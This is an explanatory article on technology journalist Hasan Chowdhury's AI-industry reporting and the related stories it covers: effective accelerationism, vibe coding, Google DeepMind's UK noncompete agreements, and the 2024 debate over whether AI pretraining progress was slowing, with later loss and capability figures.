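# Hasan Chowdhury's reporting on AI labs and the AI industry

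## Chowdhury's career and the evidence about his work

Hasan Chowdhury is a technology journalist who has written about the AI industry for Business Insider, an American business news site. He has covered a Silicon Valley movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and the practice of making software by telling an AI model what to build. Reporters on this beat also cover the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The labs publish a lot about their models but much less about their contracts and setbacks, which outsiders learn about mostly from the press.

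Descriptions of Chowdhury's Business Insider articles here come from other outlets and from works that cite them, not from the articles' own text.

### Career

Most of the firm dates in Chowdhury's career come from one short hiring notice on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. *Insider hires Chowdhury to cover venture capital* (Roush, 2021) gives December 6, 2021, as his start date at Insider, as Business Insider was then called. In October 2020 he had become a senior editor at Longitude, which Roush describes as a Financial Times publication. Before that he spent two years as a technology reporter at The Telegraph, a British newspaper, so he was there from roughly 2018 to 2020. He has a bachelor's degree from the University of Manchester and a master's from City University of London.

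In 2021 he took a job covering venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of them. The notice does not mention AI, but the subjects overlap because venture capitalists fund AI startups and some are outspoken about how AI should develop. By July 2023 he was writing about those opinions. It is unclear whether his editors ever formally moved him to an AI beat.

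It is also unclear where he works now. He was still writing for Business Insider in February 2025. An undated author note in Spectra, an online magazine of the Japanese engineering group Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, describes him as a writer for the Financial Times and the New Statesman, a British political magazine. The note could describe his work after Business Insider, but it seems to fit better with 2020 or 2021, when his job at Longitude tied him to the Financial Times. This is a guess, and the note doesn't list any articles he wrote for either publication.

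### Effective accelerationism, July 2023

On July 28, 2023, Business Insider published an article by Chowdhury whose headline began "Silicon Valley's favorite obscure theory about progress at all costs". The theory was effective accelerationism, which its followers shorten to "e/acc". They hold that unrestricted technological progress, and AI above all, will solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change. Most of them oppose regulation.

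The accelerationists' main opponents come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that an AI system with the wrong goals could eventually cause human extinction, and want AI companies to be cautious. Accelerationists usually answer that the risk is negligible, and that even if it weren't, many AI systems competing in a free market would contain it better than a government could. The two groups therefore disagree about both how large the danger is and who should handle it, and a person could agree with the accelerationists on one question but not the other.

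Chowdhury covered the movement fairly early, before the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Both critics and admirers associate that essay with the movement. In December, Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer, ran the movement's best-known pseudonymous account. The New York Times ran its own piece nine days later.

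Later writers have used the article mainly for facts about where the movement came from and who joined it. One reference entry on effective accelerationism cites Chowdhury alone for the earliest known trace of it, a May 2022 newsletter by four people who went by pseudonyms on Twitter. The same entry cites Chowdhury and the New York Times for reporting that Andreessen and another investor, Garry Tan, had added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Both facts are solid, and neither required an inside source, because anyone could have checked them in 2023 by looking at the newsletter and the profiles.

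### Vibe coding, February 2025

Chowdhury and Jyoti Mann wrote the other article, "Silicon Valley's next act: bringing 'vibe coding' to the world". Business Insider published it on February 13, 2025, eleven days after Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a social media post.

In vibe coding, a person describes the software they want in ordinary language, and a large language model (an AI system trained on text) writes the code. The person runs the result, tells the model what went wrong, and repeats this until the software works, often without reading the code. Karpathy had throwaway weekend projects in mind, but others soon had bigger plans. The article probably reported both sides of the debate, because later writers cite it, alongside other press coverage, both for advocates' claim that amateurs can now make software without long training and for critics'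 worry that nobody will be able to maintain or secure that software.

Researchers have since tried to gather the evidence on how well vibe coding works. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources on the practice and related kinds of AI-assisted programming. Of these, 190 are "grey literature", meaning material published without peer review, such as blogs and industry reports. The researchers assessed the sources' quality and credibility before analyzing them.

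Siddeeq and colleagues also rate how well the evidence supports each finding, and two of their criteria count only empirical studies. A news article can show that people were talking about a practice in February 2025, but it can do little to show whether the practice works. Even the full set of sources provides limited evidence on that question. Of the 159 sources that address outcomes, 109 report on productivity, and 22 of those offer only assertions. Most of the comparable sources report faster work in the short term and code that is harder to maintain in the long term. The reviewers label the evidence for both findings "Weak" because some sources contradict them. The evidence was still in this state nineteen months after the article appeared, so a piece written in the term's second week could not be expected to settle the question.

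### Kinds of article, and how to check them

Both pieces look like explainers, judging by their subjects and what people cite them for. To write an explainer, a reporter collects mostly public material, perhaps calls a few people, and arranges what they find so that a newcomer can follow it. The skill lies in choosing and explaining the material. Readers who doubt a claim can usually check the same posts and newsletters.

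Original reporting is harder to check because it relies on information that was not public. Google DeepMind's noncompete agreements, which bar departing employees from working for a competitor for a set period, are a good example of a subject that requires it. Employment contracts are private, so a reporter has to find someone who signed one or get a copy. Readers can't question an anonymous source, but they can check whether the company disputes the story and whether another outlet has confirmed it through its own sources, rather than just crediting the original article.

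Business reporters also spend a fair amount of time following up on other outlets' scoops. Within a day or two of the first report, they publish articles that credit it and add context or reactions from investors and researchers. The 2024 debate over whether AI progress was slowing produced many articles like this. They can be useful, sometimes more useful than the scoop, because the writer has had time to consider what it means. But they often include no new evidence that the original claim is true, so if the first report was wrong, the analysis based on it may be wrong too.

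Real articles mix these categories. An explainer may contain a new interview, and an analysis may include a detail the first outlet missed. It makes more sense to trace each claim to its source than to label the whole article.

### Why headlines and quotes say little about the reporter

The two headlines above are poor evidence of Chowdhury's own opinions. "Progress at all costs" sounds skeptical of accelerationism, and "Silicon Valley's next act" sounds enthusiastic about vibe coding. He could hold both views, but at most news organizations editors write the headlines or rewrite the reporter's suggestion, and they want readers to click. The vibe coding article also has two bylines, so even if its headline expressed an author's view, it would be unclear which author's.

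Quotes can be weak evidence of a reporter's views for a different reason. A reporter covering effective accelerationism has to quote someone who fears human extinction from AI, because the movement defines itself against that fear. Reporters who share the fear and reporters who privately think it is overblown would call the same person, so the quote barely helps a reader tell them apart.

If one side always got the last word or the harder questions across dozens of articles, that would be better evidence of the reporter's own views, though it might still reflect who returned calls or what the editor assigned. A signed opinion column or an interview in which the reporter speaks personally would be far stronger evidence.

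Second-hand accounts make the guessing even harder. An outlet that follows up a Business Insider story will normally repeat the main finding and credit Business Insider, often without naming the reporter. Follow-ups tend to leave out the caveats. They also tend to lose the original's tone and order of quotes, which are where a reporter's own view is most likely to show.

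## Google DeepMind's noncompete agreements, 2025

In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was paying some departing employees in the UK to stay out of the industry for up to a year. Chowdhury was writing for the site two months earlier, but the outlets that retold the story credit Business Insider without naming its reporters, so their coverage doesn't show what part, if any, he had in it.

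### What the story reported

The story drew on interviews with four former DeepMind employees who didn't want to be named, according to The Tatva, an Indian news site. They said the length of a noncompete depended on who was leaving. Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reports that two of them described six months as common, including for people working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Senior researchers could get a year. DeepMind kept paying their salaries during the noncompete.

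Google replied that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used noncompetes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google thus confirmed that DeepMind uses noncompetes but neither confirmed nor denied that they last six or twelve months, so those figures depend on the former employees' accounts. "Selectively" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff.

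The retellings differ on important points. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Pays AI Techies To Do Nothing Amid Industry Talent War* reports that the four sources said DeepMind had put them on extended garden leave, while other accounts say only that they described the practice. HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* says that DeepMind "routinely" enforces clauses of up to twelve months, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that it uses them "selectively". Several headlines led with the full year, although six months seems to have been more common.

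### What Nando de Freitas had already made public

On March 26, 2025, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice president of AI at Microsoft, addressed DeepMind's staff on X. He wrote that every week one of them contacted him "in despair" to ask how to escape their notice periods and noncompetes. He told them not to sign such contracts and called the practice an "abuse of power", adding that no American corporation should have that much power, especially in Europe. He also named two DeepMind leaders he considered sympathetic and suggested that staff complain to them.

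Readers of the post already knew that DeepMind had noncompetes and long notice periods, and that some employees badly wanted out. Business Insider added how long the restrictions lasted, which employees got which length, that employees were still paid during them, and how Google responded. It also gave examples of the harm to employees, such as losing jobs at start-ups that couldn't wait.

Some retellings mix up the sources. TechSpot credits de Freitas with saying the contracts can sideline people for up to a year, but its quotes from him include no duration. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* credits that figure to Business Insider, probably correctly. HR Grapevine attributes the phrase "abuse of power" to an unnamed former Google employee, apparently merging de Freitas with one of the anonymous sources.

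De Freitas had a stake in the matter, since Microsoft competes with Google for the same researchers and some of the people who wrote to him wanted jobs. For the same reasons, he would have heard about the problem before most people did, and his post gave any reporter covering the industry a lead.

### How a noncompete with garden leave works

A UK contract can keep a departing researcher from joining a rival through a notice period followed by a noncompete. During the notice period, the researcher is still an employee, and the employer can tell them to stay at home on full pay, which is garden leave in the strict sense. The noncompete starts when the job ends and lasts a set number of months. France, Germany and Italy make employers pay for those months. The UK doesn't, but DeepMind reportedly paid anyway, and the press called the whole arrangement garden leave.

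The retellings don't give the length of DeepMind's notice periods or explain whether time at home during notice counted toward the noncompete. "Up to a year" could therefore mean a year in total or a year on top of the notice. If the noncompete began after the notice ended, a hypothetical researcher with three months' notice and a six-month noncompete who resigned on January 1 would spend the notice at home and remain employed until March 31. The noncompete would then run until September 30, and the researcher could start work at a rival on October 1.

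One former employee called a year's delay "forever in AI". Structural engineering changes little in a year, but an AI researcher who spends a year at home returns to find that newer models have replaced the ones they worked on and that former colleagues have run a year's more experiments. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, these researchers are valuable partly because they have experience running enormous experiments, and they can't gain more of that experience at home.

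Reading published research only partly helps researchers on leave keep up, because labs don't publish everything promptly. In the same month as the noncompete story, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative AI papers. Those researchers could be reading results that insiders had known for half a year.

The delay can also cost researchers money, even if they receive their full salary while they wait. By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. People who joined before the listings stood to gain the most, and a researcher who had to wait a year might have joined too late.

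If a researcher's knowledge goes out of date quickly, so do the secrets they know. After six months away, much of what they know about an unreleased model may be worthless to a rival, so the first half of a one-year noncompete is easier to defend than the second.

### The employer's case and the employees' case

Google's statement cited only the "sensitive nature" of its work. The argument is presumably that a confidentiality clause can stop someone from taking documents, but does much less to stop a researcher who knows that an expensive experiment failed from quietly steering a new employer away from repeating it. Google would struggle to prove that this had happened, but it can easily check whether someone has started work at OpenAI. Employers in other industries say similar things. *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) quotes Mark Callaghan, an employment lawyer,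 who says many firms in London's financial district consider noncompetes "essential protection" against key people leaving quickly with relationships and business strategy.

Another argument for noncompetes is that a company will train its staff more if those staff can't take what they learn straight to a competitor. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) cites a 2019 study that linked a move from no enforcement to average enforcement with a 14% increase in training to teach or upgrade skills. The evidence from the UK is weaker. The UK's competition regulator found slightly more formal on-the-job training where noncompetes applied, but no increase in other types of training.

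The employees' case is that people should be able to work where they like, and that the threat of leaving gets them better pay. The department cites a 2021 study in which stronger enforcement of noncompetes cut earnings by as much as 4%. Noncompetes also hurt people who never signed one, such as a start-up founder who can't hire anyone with the right experience.

Neither body of evidence fits DeepMind very well, because the studies cover workers in general, most of whom have much less bargaining power than a Gemini researcher. Tom's Hardware suggests that experienced AI staff should be able to turn these contracts down because they are in such demand. Perhaps some did, although the department reports that few British employees who knew about a noncompete before signing tried to negotiate it. The most serious objection to noncompetes is that they leave people without an income. DeepMind avoids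 this by continuing to pay them, but the complaint about lost time still applies.

The retellings treat the noncompetes as a matter of careers and competition. AI safety came up in a later dispute over a different clause. In November 2026, DeepMind staff challenged a lifelong ban on disparaging the company, warning that it could silence concerns about AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google said it would ease the terms for new hires.

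### California, the UK and the plans for reform

California doesn't enforce noncompetes, and in 2023 the state extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. Some DeepMind employees reportedly thought about moving there for that reason. The move might not have freed them, since a British court could still have enforced a contract signed in London.

In principle, UK law is closer to California's than this suggests. According to the Department for Business and Trade, a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. But a court considers this only if someone challenges the clause, and the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, so many people obey clauses that a judge might have thrown out. Delay also hurts the employee, because a researcher who wins after eight months has already lost most of the year.

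Google's claim about market standards is fairly well supported on length. When an earlier government surveyed businesses, six months was the most common term and twelve months came second. DeepMind's longest reported term is twelve months, and courts are likely to accept anything longer only in exceptional circumstances. But a common term can still be unreasonable for a particular person, and none of the retellings mentions a court ruling on a DeepMind contract.

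British governments have talked about reform for years. In May 2023, ministers announced a three-month cap and then took no action. The department's working paper, published in November 2025, reopened the question with several options:

- A cap on length, possibly stricter for large companies. At three months, it would halve a six-month noncompete and cut a one-year term by three quarters.
- A complete ban.
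- A ban for people who earn less than a set salary, which would probably do nothing for senior AI researchers.
- A combination of a salary threshold and a cap.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham then promised legislation in a speech in Manchester on October 9, 2026, which the government published as *PM speech at the Innovation Nation Summit*. He gave no detail of what the law would do, as Crane (2026) pointed out the same day in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*. The Budget gave employers little more clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. The reasonableness test still applies until Parliament passes legislation.

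In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by DeepMind alumni, published an open letter in which 20 founders called for an end to noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*.

The founders had good reason to include all three. Ward-Brennan argues that if the government banned only noncompetes, firms would use garden leave more. Lyon (2026) reports in *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses* that finance and big technology companies already ask for as much as 18 months' notice. The switch would be expensive for most employers, because they would have to start paying people to stay at home. DeepMind reportedly does this already, so it could lengthen its notice periods at little extra cost, and its researchers might wait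 just as long as before to join a competitor. The UK's AI minister has said that the government will look at long notice periods too.

### Departures from DeepMind since the story

Shortly after the story, DeepMind appeared fairly good at keeping employees. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that DeepMind had retained 78% of employees hired over the previous two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 67% at OpenAI. However, engineers were almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to go the other way.

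Google DeepMind had more trouble keeping senior staff in 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI. Within days, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced he was moving to Anthropic. In August, chief scientist Jeff Dean left with several colleagues to launch a start-up.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives broader numbers from the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, which was still under way when Zeki compiled the data, it hired about two. Of those who had left in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

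At least 60% of recent leavers ended up at a direct competitor. That could be true even if the noncompetes worked, because a noncompete delays a move rather than forbidding it forever. Someone who sat out a full year before joining Anthropic still counts as a departure to Anthropic. The published figures include neither the date each person stopped work nor the date they started again, so they can't be used to measure the delay.

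The fall from 12 to two is also less informative than it looks. If DeepMind hired five-sixths fewer people, its ratio would drop that far even with the same number leaving. Noncompetes could even have contributed to the fall by deterring recruits who had read about them, though the data provide no test of this. And the figures are global, while the reported noncompetes applied to UK staff.

Staff also had other reasons to leave. Current and former employees told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, falling morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Fortune (2026) also cites delayed models and a fight with staff over defense contracts. These factors could have increased departures even if the noncompetes were holding many people back, and nobody knows how many would have left without the agreements.

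A better test would compare DeepMind's researchers in London with equally senior colleagues in California, where Google can't enforce a noncompete, and measure how long each group took to start work at a rival. Even then, the two groups would face different job markets. Google could make the comparison using its personnel records, but outsiders would have to rely on public profiles, which people on garden leave may not update until they start their next job.

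## The debate over slowing AI progress, 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters published the first major reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting less improvement than they had hoped for from their newest models. The debate that followed came between Chowdhury's articles on effective accelerationism and vibe coding. The outlets that followed up credit those three and don't mention Chowdhury, so their coverage doesn't show what, if anything, he wrote about the debate.

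People in the debate often conflated the claim that pretraining was bringing smaller gains with the claim that AI progress as a whole was slowing. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Companies keep improving a model after that stage, so AI could keep advancing quickly even if pretraining stalled.

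### Scaling and diminishing returns

Developers score a model's predictions during pretraining with a number called the loss, or log-perplexity, where lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the score for that word. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The loss is the average score over all tokens, which can be words or parts of words.

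Scaling means improving models by using more data, more computing power and larger networks. DeepLearning.AI's *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* traces the industry's belief in scaling to a 2020 paper, which found that performance rose predictably with the size of the model and its dataset. A 2022 paper recommended doubling both the model and the data for every fourfold increase in computing power. A hundredfold increase would therefore require ten times as much text. Neither paper established that the pattern would hold for much larger models.

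These "scaling laws" already include diminishing returns. They are power laws, in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage, so the absolute gains shrink as spending grows. A model could therefore disappoint people and still match the laws' predictions. Showing that the laws had failed would have required comparing a model's loss with the predicted loss, but the leaks of November 2024 mostly consisted of impressions of how much each model had improved on the last.

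### The reports on Orion, Gemini and Claude

The first story, "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows", by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati in The Information, was about a model in development that OpenAI called Orion internally. Employees who had tested Orion said it beat OpenAI's existing models, but by less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (November 9, 2024). Orion had already matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the rest of training apparently improved it much less than the company expected.

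MacRumors' *AI Companies Reportedly Struggling to Improve Latest Models* (2024) summarized Bloomberg's report on November 13. Willison (2024) credits the report to Rachel Metz, Shirin Ghaffary, Dina Bass and Julia Love. In the full text, which NDTV carried, two people told Bloomberg that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets and struggled with coding questions it hadn't trained on. Three people said the next Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but by less than it should have been, given its size and cost.

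Bloomberg had its own sources, but since both outlets kept theirs anonymous, some of the same OpenAI employees may have spoken to both.

Some retellings made the news sound worse. Futurism wrote that OpenAI researchers saw no improvement in areas like coding. TechRadar's *OpenAI's next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck* quotes The Information's milder wording, that Orion "isn't reliably better than its predecessor" at certain tasks. Futurism also wrote that Bloomberg compared Orion's gain with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Bloomberg used the smaller jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Falling short of the smaller jump is worse for OpenAI, so Futurism understated the problem on this point.

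### Scarce data, cost and high hopes

The reports put much of the blame on data. Companies had already used most of the good text on the web, and Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a shortage of code to train on. OpenAI tried synthetic data (text generated by other models), but employees said this made Orion too much like the older models.

The other suspected cause of a slowdown was cost. In *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024), Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, said that GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much computing power as GPT-3. Another increase of that size could take up to a million specialized chips, more than any cluster then had. Comparing Orion with GPT-4 is therefore rather unfair, because if OpenAI couldn't scale up by the same factor, the scaling laws predicted a smaller gain.

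Sevilla also thought people at the labs had expected too much, such as a model that could write a PhD thesis. Disappointed employees can reliably report that they are disappointed, but how far a model falls short depends on what they expected of it.

Others drew much bigger conclusions. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's reliance on scaling, told Booth that "it seems like we are stuck". Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, warned of a "Third AI Winter", a collapse in funding like those that followed earlier booms. The leaks couldn't support these conclusions, because they described three unfinished models, and OpenAI was still improving Orion.

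### What Altman and Amodei denied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to a post by Marcus with "there is no wall." The company declined to comment on Orion. His reply did not mention Orion and could be true even if both reports were entirely accurate.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more careful. Anthropic referred Bloomberg to a podcast released before the article, in which Amodei called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain. He acknowledged that the industry could run out of data. He still planned to release 3.5 Opus but wouldn't say when. An Anthropic spokesperson told Booth that the company had seen no deviation from the scaling laws. Again, this could be true even if a large, expensive model had improved only a little.

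Both men had companies to fund, and Amodei said that if Anthropic couldn't produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and the best-known figure on the other side, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had an interest too, because he had just started a rival lab with much less money and computing power. As Booth points out, an end to scaling would have helped that lab catch up.

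### Reasoning models as another route

OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, before the reports came out. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, which uses more computing power per answer. Developers train one by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, which then learns by trial and error to maximize some goal (Fortune, 2025). On a math problem, for example, the model writes out many attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers.

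This partly gets around the data shortage. The developer needs problems with checkable answers, and the model generates the worked solutions. In 2024 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Booth that good data was especially scarce in reasoning and mathematics. Mathematics also has many answers that a computer can check.

Sophie Lebrecht, chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI, told Tech Brew that pretraining performance was saturating but that there was "a ton of opportunity" in the later stages, according to *Top AI models may have hit a wall*.

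### How Orion turned out

OpenAI released Orion on February 27, 2025, as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet" and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, Altman warned that the model wasn't a reasoning model and "won't crush benchmarks". Fortune wrote that the model never showed the across-the-board leap OpenAI had wanted.

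Outsiders could not measure the disappointment until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4.5 scored 0.876, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but by only about 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On this measure, Orion was the smaller step, as Bloomberg's sources had said.

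机器之心 also reports scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. These scores reflect the finished model, including the effects of reinforcement learning, while the loss reflects only pretraining.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
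| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (Orion) | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on capabilities. o1 had essentially the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, and o3 scored 22 points higher. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so capabilities rose substantially while people were asking whether progress had stalled. Capability scores also rose from 130 to 140.5 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, although all three had a loss of 0.279.

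### Pretraining since 2024

In 2024 it was reasonable to say that pretraining was bringing smaller gains, but a mistake to treat this as permanent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. By November an unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732.

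OpenAI measured all of this on its own code. Adding more code to the training data could lower that loss without much improving a model's predictions of other text. But this quirk of OpenAI's test is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster. It went from 0.279 to 0.250 in the fourteen months to April 2026, and then to 0.225 in an unreleased model seven months later.

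According to 机器之心, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found no jump in the pace of the capabilities index comparable to the sevenfold acceleration in loss, so models aren't necessarily becoming capable seven times as fast.

In 2024 Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Booth that a few months was too short to judge by, and said, "You could hit a plateau and then hit extremely rapid gains." Progress in pretraining roughly followed that pattern.

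Better methods explain much of the recovery, at least at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress, meaning ways to get a better model from the same computing power. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

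Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The datasets improved partly because their makers got better at extracting and filtering text, which a lab can still do after it has collected most of the web. However, the largest of these training runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of 10^26, so the split could be quite different at a frontier lab.

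Booth warned in 2024 that rules based on computing power would become somewhat less effective if progress came to depend more on better methods. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and most of the 2026 Claude models fall below that threshold.

### Progress on paid work

Benchmark scores can rise without a model becoming much more useful, so tests built from real jobs are helpful. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

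That is very hard to reconcile with a general slowdown, though the sixteenfold rise probably exaggerates how much the agents improved. The index doesn't count near misses, so a modest improvement could greatly raise the score of an agent whose work was almost good enough on many projects. Fable 5.2 also fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. Because the index starts in October 2025, it can't show how fast agents were improving when the Orion story broke. The capability scores of o1 and o3 are better evidence for that period.
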